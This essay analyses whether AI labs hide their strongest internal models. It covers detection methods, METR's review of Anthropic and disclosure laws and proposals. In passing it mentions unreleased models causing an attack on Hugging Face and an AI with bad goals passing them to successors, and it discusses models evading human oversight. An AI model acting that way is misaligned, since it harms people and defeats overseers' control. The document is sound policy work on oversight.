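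|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 170 | 165 | 5 | 165 | 5 |
| 1 March | 177.5 | 167.5 | 10 | 167.5 | 10 |
| 1 May | 185 | 170 | 15 | 170 | 15 |
| 1 July | 192.5 | 177.5 | 15 | 172.5 | 20 |
| 1 September | 200 | 185 | 15 | 175 | 25 |
| 1 January, a year on | 215 | 200 | 15 | 180 | 35 |

Until May, the two policies look the same from outside. Before the speed-up began, the lab had already finished every model it released in those months, so each launch was ordinary even as the gap tripled, and nobody had to deceive anyone.

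The policies first lead to different releases in July. A lab that keeps its delay at four months releases a model that is 7.5 points better than the last, three times the usual jump. Outsiders would see releases at the usual intervals but with larger jumps, starting six months after the research sped up. They would probably notice, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the 2024 acceleration clearly in the scores of released models. But a single score can be off by several points, so a careful observer might wait for the September launch before concluding that progress had sped up.

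If an accelerating lab keeps its release jumps at 2.5 points, the gap between its internal and released models grows. After a year, its best internal model is 35 points ahead of the one it sells. The model it sells that January is only as good as the one its staff had the previous March, so the delay has grown from four months to more than nine. An accelerating lab can keep either its delay or the size of its jumps normal, but not both for long.

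Outsiders could not detect this second policy from the release record while it lasted, because the release dates and scores would be exactly those of a lab that never sped up, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. They would need a leak, a published result or a date in a system card.

A real lab also couldn't sell models that improve by 2.5 points at a time if its competitors' models were improving by 5. But it could release improvements just large enough to stay slightly ahead of them, and outsiders would then learn more from its launches about its rivals' progress than about its own. This would be easiest for a lab with a large lead.

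### What Mythos Preview looked like from outside

Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 but restricted the much stronger Mythos Preview to its partners. Opus 4.7 scored only about a point higher than Opus 4.6. Someone who tracked only general releases would have seen nothing unusual, because Opus 4.7 stayed on the earlier straight-line trend, as a reader pointed out in a comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

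But Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's test results, so outsiders could measure the jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the two months between the release of Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of normal progress. It converts Mythos Preview's score into the length of task the model could complete half the time, and gets 87 hours, compared with about 12 for Opus 4.6. The 87-hour figure is extrapolated from benchmark scores, so it is less reliable than a direct measurement.

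Even a real jump of that size wouldn't prove that research had sped up. Todd lists other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. One data point can be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up. Or it may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring forward later progress, but compute can't keep growing at that rate. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Later models would help separate these explanations, because faster research would produce several large jumps rather than the single jump expected from a one-off increase in size.

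### Why a lab might keep its best model

Once a model can do AI research, a lab gives up some research whenever it uses its chips to serve customers. Patel argues that the leading labs expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first than by selling a little more of what they have now.

Releasing a model also takes work that research doesn't need. Patel mentions classifiers to block misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, and the time of lawyers and press officers. At a company with thousands of employees, some of this work takes little away from research, since the lawyers wouldn't otherwise be improving the training method. But the lab also has to train the model for customers' tasks, such as making slides, which it may not need for its own research. That training takes more away from research, because it uses researchers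 and chips that the lab could put to work on the next model.

Labs may also fear the public's reaction. Patel thinks AI is probably a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If each new release then threatened another group of workers, a lab might prefer to improve its models in secret to avoid provoking the government. The forum essay adds that a lab might fear nationalisation, or want rivals to think the race is less urgent than it is.

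A lab might also keep a model secret for fear of theft, since a hostile state that stole a model capable of research could quickly close the gap with the leading lab. Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from distilling it, though someone could still steal its weights. A lab that tightens its security for one reason may also become more secretive in general.

Big Technology's commercial argument for selling products instead of models doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It applies best to a lab with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in July 2026, because a lab far ahead of its rivals can still sell access to its models at a high markup.

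### Why it might release the model anyway

The usual argument against a secret speed-up is that labs need money. The forum essay estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost roughly $10 billion to $100 billion, a guess from the middle of a range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have funded projects on that scale (OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025), but they like to see users and revenue. According to Big Technology, keeping the best models off the market would probably destroy the labs' income from selling access to them, just as the labs were preparing to go public.

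This is a good argument that a lab wouldn't stop selling models, but the lab in the scenario still sells them. It can earn the revenue it needs from good models without selling its best ones. Competition puts more pressure on it to release its best, because a weaker model earns little if a rival sells a better one.

The same distinction weakens the argument from recruitment. A lab can attract talented people with a popular distilled model, and it will need fewer recruits if it automates more of its research. It would be harder to replace what the lab learns from users, who find uses and failures that its own staff would miss. The uses and failures of a weaker model may be a poor guide to those of the stronger one. One frontier-lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues saw "vast incentives for [labs] to trade with the rest of the world", because labs know much less about other fields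 than about AI.

Leaks may be the most serious obstacle to secrecy. The forum essay argues that AI workers would keep secrets better than people do, since a lab can monitor everything the AIs write, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. The remaining human employees could still talk, but the public might dismiss their warnings as hype. According to the essay, people would take them more seriously if the AI had caused harm in the real world.

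The reaction to Mills' November 2026 report on unreleased models gives some idea of what would happen. Politicians responded even though the report contained no test scores. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. Mills also notes that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the public had already learned something about them from the harm they caused. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had replaced most of its researchers with AI, and a lab that had would have fewer people who could talk.

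### What researchers expected

In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 researchers gave a clear answer about whether labs would release models capable of research. Ten expected labs to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company or the government.

According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use. That figure is higher, but the prediction is looser, since someone can believe it and still expect the public to get a version of each model eventually.

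The reasons for secrecy were mostly competition and scarce chips, though six interviews also raised theft, copying or misuse. Seven raised government intervention as a reason against secrecy. One participant thought that if a lab tried to keep such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Three doubted that labs could preserve a lead through secrecy, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and other researchers make the same discoveries.

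These numbers describe what 20 people expected and shouldn't be read as a 50% probability. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through other participants, so people who take the idea seriously are probably overrepresented. The lead author alone sorted the reasons into categories, and Claude classified the answers behind the 50% and 20% figures.

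The forecast has so far been partly wrong. Field and colleagues defined the relevant systems broadly, as ones that can meaningfully contribute to building frontier models, and labs were selling such systems throughout 2026, including Fable 5. The systems they kept internal were usually the newest versions, which is closer to the mixed answers than to either simple one.

### Would spare computing capacity give the lab away?

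Data centres are hard to hide, so an outsider might look for computing power that a lab's known activities can't explain:

unexplained capacity = total capacity − serving customers − ordinary research and training

According to the forum essay, someone might notice that a lab had far more computing capacity than its public models needed, but this would probably be very hard because outsiders would have to know how much computing each model takes to run and how much people use it.

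Suppose a lab has 1,000 megawatts of data centres, and outsiders estimate that customers use 300 to 600 megawatts and ordinary research and training use 250 to 500. Subtracting these estimates from the total leaves anywhere from −100 to 450 megawatts unexplained. The estimates therefore fit both a lab that uses no capacity in secret and one that secretly uses nearly half.

Distillation makes the calculation even harder. If serving customers takes 500 megawatts and the lab switches to a distilled model that uses a fifth as much power for the same requests, it frees 400 megawatts for research. Customers may notice only that the model answers faster. The data centres look the same from above whichever model they run, and the lab would probably have built most of them before the speed-up began.

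Heavy internal use isn't suspicious in itself either. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes massive internal spending on computing for AI research in a list of Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic. A shortage of capacity for customers is just as ambiguous. In April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raised the possibility that the warnings about dangerous models were a cover story for a lack of computing power. Even if they were, outsiders couldn't tell whether customer demand or internal research had caused the shortage.

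The method might catch an extreme case, such as a lab that tripled its capacity while its sales stayed flat and it trained no larger models. It would probably have missed the best-documented speed-up so far, which METR found at Anthropic in 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused that acceleration.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports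 that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, so the acceleration was well short of the self-sustaining process in the scenarios.

METR's figures include unreleased models, so they can show how much the public record had missed. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it was higher because METR had added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Most of the acceleration was therefore visible without those models, and the difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty.

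The unreleased models mattered more for interpreting the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large step with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer internal models make that argument hard to defend. METR listed three: one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after the report, so one of the three may have been about to be released.

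If the same ratio held on Epoch AI's index, a lab that used to gain 15 points a year would now gain 28.5, and a four-month delay would hide 9.5 points instead of 5. These estimates may be too high, since METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public frontier showed no comparable acceleration up to August 2026, though it tracks the best model from any lab.

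Well-informed outsiders had still underestimated the speed-up. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi thinks they should have known, because Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. The company's own documents were therefore a better guide than its release dates.

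### How secret was it?

Anthropic did several things that a lab trying to hide an acceleration would avoid. It published figures on AI's share of its research in *When AI builds itself*, shared unreleased models' scores with METR, and gave METR access to staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which a company would be unlikely to do if its main aim were to get the most research out of its best model.

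But before METR's report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Researchers gave Field and colleagues much the same reasons for expecting secrecy. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much Anthropic has sped up, but they have to trust METR about the causes and what might slow it down. No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

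On 30 November, Anthropic announced a hold on general releases. This moved it closer to the scenario in one respect, because its staff may have frontier models that customers won't get for some time. But a complete, public stop is easy to see, so nobody would mistake it for a normal release schedule.

Some of Mills' sources favour a policy that would be harder to spot, in which labs keep their most advanced models and let outsiders benefit only through products for business, science and mathematics. In July, Altman rejected the idea of hoarding the best models, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

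## Which disclosures would make a release schedule easier to read?

Outsiders could explain most gaps between releases if they knew when a lab started training its next model, when staff began using it, and how good it was. If training hasn't started, the lab is slowing down or isn't ready. If training began long ago and staff still aren't using the model, the run has probably gone badly. Labs usually keep these facts private until launch, but some laws already give regulators a few of them, and several proposals would go further.

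### What the law asks about models that stay inside

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, have nearly identical rules on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, describes both laws as they stood in January 2026. A company must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which under these laws means giving a third party access. For models that only its own staff use, a large developer must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks it has assessed, such as a model getting around human oversight.

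If a summary mentioned an unreleased model, officials would know that the lab was using one, which makes withholding more likely than stagnation. The public would learn nothing from the summary, and officials might not find out much sooner than everyone else. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but a summary covering the whole first quarter couldn't have been ready before 31 March, a week before Anthropic published the system card. If staff had started using the model in early April, a quarterly summary might not have mentioned it until July.

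Labs also have a lot of freedom in what they report. Both laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word, so a lab could describe months of heavy use as testing. The lab also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a lab assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change looked important.

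Officials get summaries rather than test results and can't independently verify the summaries. They also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. New York will require large developers to register, which will identify the companies but not the models they have built. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its existing safety policy.

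Incident reports are faster. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The developer must also note in the report any link to internal use. But these reports reveal an unreleased model only when it is involved in a critical safety incident.

European law is less clear. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers a general-purpose model once its developer builds it into a system for the company's own use, because the Act's explanatory text treats such a model as on the market. But they also expect regulators to see only a high-level safety framework for a purely internal model, since the detailed model report is due when a company places a model on the market. These readings seem to conflict, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market,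 the detailed report should be due as well.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign to show how they comply with the Act, requires the detailed report to describe how the developer has used the model, including to build other models. A regulator with that report could tell whether the lab was using an unreleased model to build its next one, which matters when interpreting a gap between releases.

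All these laws require the most from a company when it releases a model. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that this could delay public releases while internal use continues. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a stronger version of the same weakness. It would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but its ban on non-compliant models applies only to release, so it wouldn't threaten a lab that had no plans to release its model.

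### Reporting when training and internal use begin

Amodei's November proposals would supply the missing dates, at least to regulators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that frontier companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that companies would give sensitive material to independent evaluators or regulators and wouldn't necessarily have to publish it.

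Under this rule, regulators could have checked Anthropic's claim that it moved pretraining from November to January. They would still have needed the original plan, because a missing assessment in November shows only that training hadn't started, not that the lab had planned to start then.

A lab could obscure the dates without lying, by calling the first weeks of a large training run an experiment or calling a new model a continuation of an old one. Anthropic has continued small-scale research during its delay, and a regulator would need a clear threshold for when such work becomes the training of a new model.

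Anthropic's earlier proposal called for less frequent reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 framework in which the largest developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. The 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5 could fall entirely between two such reports.

### Scores for models the public can't use

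Dates can show that a model exists, but outsiders also need some idea of how good it is. Meta also used Behemoth internally, and it was a disappointment. Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer about the models they use for their own research and engineering. Four are directly relevant to release gaps.

| What the lab would report | To whom, and when | What it would show about a gap |
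|---|---|---|
| Scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research | Public or regulators, at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner | Scores far above the public model's suggest withholding; flat scores suggest stagnation or a slowdown |
| How internal models are related to public ones | Auditors and regulators first, the public after a short delay | Whether a new small model came from a stronger one that the lab has kept |
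| Share of internal computing that goes to running these models | A rounded figure for the public or details for regulators, averaged over a month | A rising share suggests that staff rely on them more |
| Roughly how many employees have access | No fixed schedule | Wide access suggests a working tool and not a small trial |

Benchmark scores for unreleased models would help most. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, so a rule requiring labs to publish scores within 90 days of training a model would have revealed GPT-4's scores well before launch. But readers can't tell from flat scores alone whether a lab is stuck or has paused training on purpose, so they would also need the training dates.

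The computing figure is harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues count models that customers can also use, so the share could rise simply because engineers had switched to Fable 5.2. To learn about withheld models, outsiders would need a separate figure for models that aren't on sale.

Labs have understandable objections to publishing all this. It could tip off competitors about a training run, and news of a sharp rise in internal computing could make rivals speed up their own automated research. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public summaries and sending the details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. That protects the lab, but most people would still be guessing about unreleased models from release dates.

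A lab could answer every question in the table and still hide a large lead. If its public model already scores 96% on a benchmark, a far better internal model can score at most four points higher. Charnock and colleagues warn that the strongest models may be near the maximum score on the two tests they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The lab could also allow its internal model little computation during the tests, or classify none of its updates as major and wait the full 90 days.

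### OpenAI's pretraining figures

OpenAI went further than any of these rules require when it published a chart of its models' log-perplexity scores on 22 November 2026. According to Raschka, the chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by an unreleased internal model. Lower scores are better, and thezvi sees a further improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra only five days earlier, so outsiders quickly learned that the company already had a better base model.

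If OpenAI now goes six months without a flagship release, that one point on the chart will largely rule out stalled pretraining as the explanation. Post-training could still have gone badly, the model could be too expensive to sell, as GPT-4.5 nearly was, or it could have failed a safety test, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

The scores also give a rough idea of what a hidden model might do. Free Press Journal reports that a model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade, and that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. A model at 0.76 gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 47%, compared with about 50% at 0.69. Nobody can reliably predict what abilities this seemingly small difference will bring.

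Outsiders can't repeat the measurement. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and no other lab has published comparable figures. Even if they did, labs cut text into tokens in different ways, which changes the score. One partial remedy is to measure per character:

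log-perplexity per character = log-perplexity per token × number of tokens ÷ number of characters

Suppose two labs test their models on the same 1,000 characters, and lower scores are better. The first lab's software cuts the text into 250 tokens, and its model scores 0.80 per token. The second lab's cuts it into 200 tokens, and its model scores 0.95. The second model predicts the text slightly better, scoring 0.19 per character against 0.20 for the first, even though its score per token is worse. Comparing scores per character doesn't correct for the other big difference between labs, which is that one may have trained its model on text much more like the test.

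Pachocki wants labs not only to publish scores but also to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. Labs might then go longer between releases to stay within the limit. A lab whose score had stopped just short of the limit would probably be waiting on purpose, while one whose score had stopped far short of it would more likely be stuck. Outsiders could tell the difference only if labs kept publishing their scores. And since perplexity measures only pretraining, a lab could stop at the limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

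### Evaluators inside the labs

Every measure so far depends on what the lab chooses to write down. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would, among other things, check whether a lab follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

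Such evaluators could settle almost any question about a gap, because they could see the training calendar, the test results and what staff were using. For example, METR's review of Anthropic revealed roughly when three unreleased models had finished training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would be free to publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

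Those restrictions matter a great deal because labs often consider the facts that would explain a gap commercially sensitive. thezvi says Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not the full access the labs promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Hot Air, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's plans, argues that the likely evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Readers can reject its account of his motives and still think a government or an independent fund should pay the evaluators.

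An evaluator could avoid some of the conflict over secrets by answering the same narrow question every month, such as whether the lab's staff are using a model clearly better than anything on sale. A yes would confirm that the lab is withholding a model without revealing how the lab built it. If the evaluator always answered, the lab couldn't hide good or bad news by staying silent.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

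Amodei also wants a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Diario TI reports that a qualified government agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. He wants to stop AI from building ever better AI faster than people can follow. Mynavi News says the wait would give human researchers time to study each new model, and that Anthropic's own 14-day trial counts from the end of training.

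The proposed wait wouldn't require a lab to release anything, so during a gap between releases, a lab could still be using an unreleased model for research after the wait ended. But the wait would weaken one reason for withholding a new model. A lab that can't yet use the model for research gives up less by letting customers use it, although it could instead use the chips to continue research with its previous model.

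Patel would add the condition that the public must have had a model for at least 90 days before a lab uses it to build a successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, describes this change as starting the wait at release. The change makes a large difference when a lab delays a release. The table assumes that training ends on 1 January and that both legal waits last 90 days.

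| Public release | No rule | Anthropic's 14-day trial | Amodei's proposal | Patel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 January | 15 January | 1 April | 1 April |
| 1 May | 1 January | 15 January | 1 April | 30 July |
| Never | 1 January | 15 January | 1 April | Never |

Each date is the first on which the model could help build its successor. Under Patel's amendment, a lab that obeyed the rule couldn't use a hidden model to speed up its research, however long the gap. Withholding a model would also hurt the lab so much that a long silence would be better evidence of stagnation, or of safeguards that weren't ready.

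The rule would have disrupted Anthropic's schedule in 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so even an uninterrupted 90 days would have ended on 7 September, six days after Anthropic launched their successors. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the clock stops when a government takes a model offline, as happened to Fable 5 three days after launch.

Labs could find ways around both versions. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work, and research on controlling a model often improves it too. If the wait applies only to a large jump in ability, a lab could train in smaller steps and never trigger it. Under Patel's version, a lab might also be tempted to make a token release, with a price so high or capacity so limited that few people could use the model.

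Amodei's fifth principle would let regulators block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safety improvements. He proposes no specific thresholds. If an agency published these decisions, they would explain the resulting gaps in a lab's release schedule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports on a much stricter proposal, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. A ban would give a lab near the legal limit reasons both to stop releasing models and to hide what it had.

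### Is it safer to release a model or keep it inside?

AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that labs shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If an AI with bad goals does a lab's research, it can pass those goals on to a more capable successor. By the time people debate whether to release that successor, it may be too late to correct it. Delaying release also leaves the public and governments knowing less about what AI can do, and gives a few people in the lab more power over everyone else. In a footnote, AI Futures Notes proposes a rule much like Patel's, that if a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the lab should preferably release it before using it for that work.

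The most obvious objection is that criminals and terrorists would get the model too. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It is less sure that a delay would reduce the danger over several years, because wider release also helps defenders and shows people what to prepare for.

Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. This argument works well if the lab fears that it can't control the model, but less well if it fears only misuse by customers. A model that does exactly what it is told could help a terrorist make a weapon and still be fairly safe in the hands of a few vetted engineers. Patel does allow labs time to build safeguards first, but if those safeguards never became good enough, his rule would permanently bar the lab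 from using even a perfectly obedient model in its research.

The risk of theft is a weaker reason to withhold a model, since keeping it off the market doesn't protect its weights. AI Futures Notes adds that a model that would be unacceptably dangerous in the wrong hands may be too dangerous to train.

The concern that release helps rivals is harder to dismiss. Competitors could distil a released model or use it for their own research, which would shrink the leader's advantage and speed up the whole field. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Both AI Futures Notes and Patel suggest that public versions could refuse to do frontier AI research. That would give rivals less help, but it would also prevent customers and independent testers from measuring the ability that best indicates how fast the lab might be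 moving.
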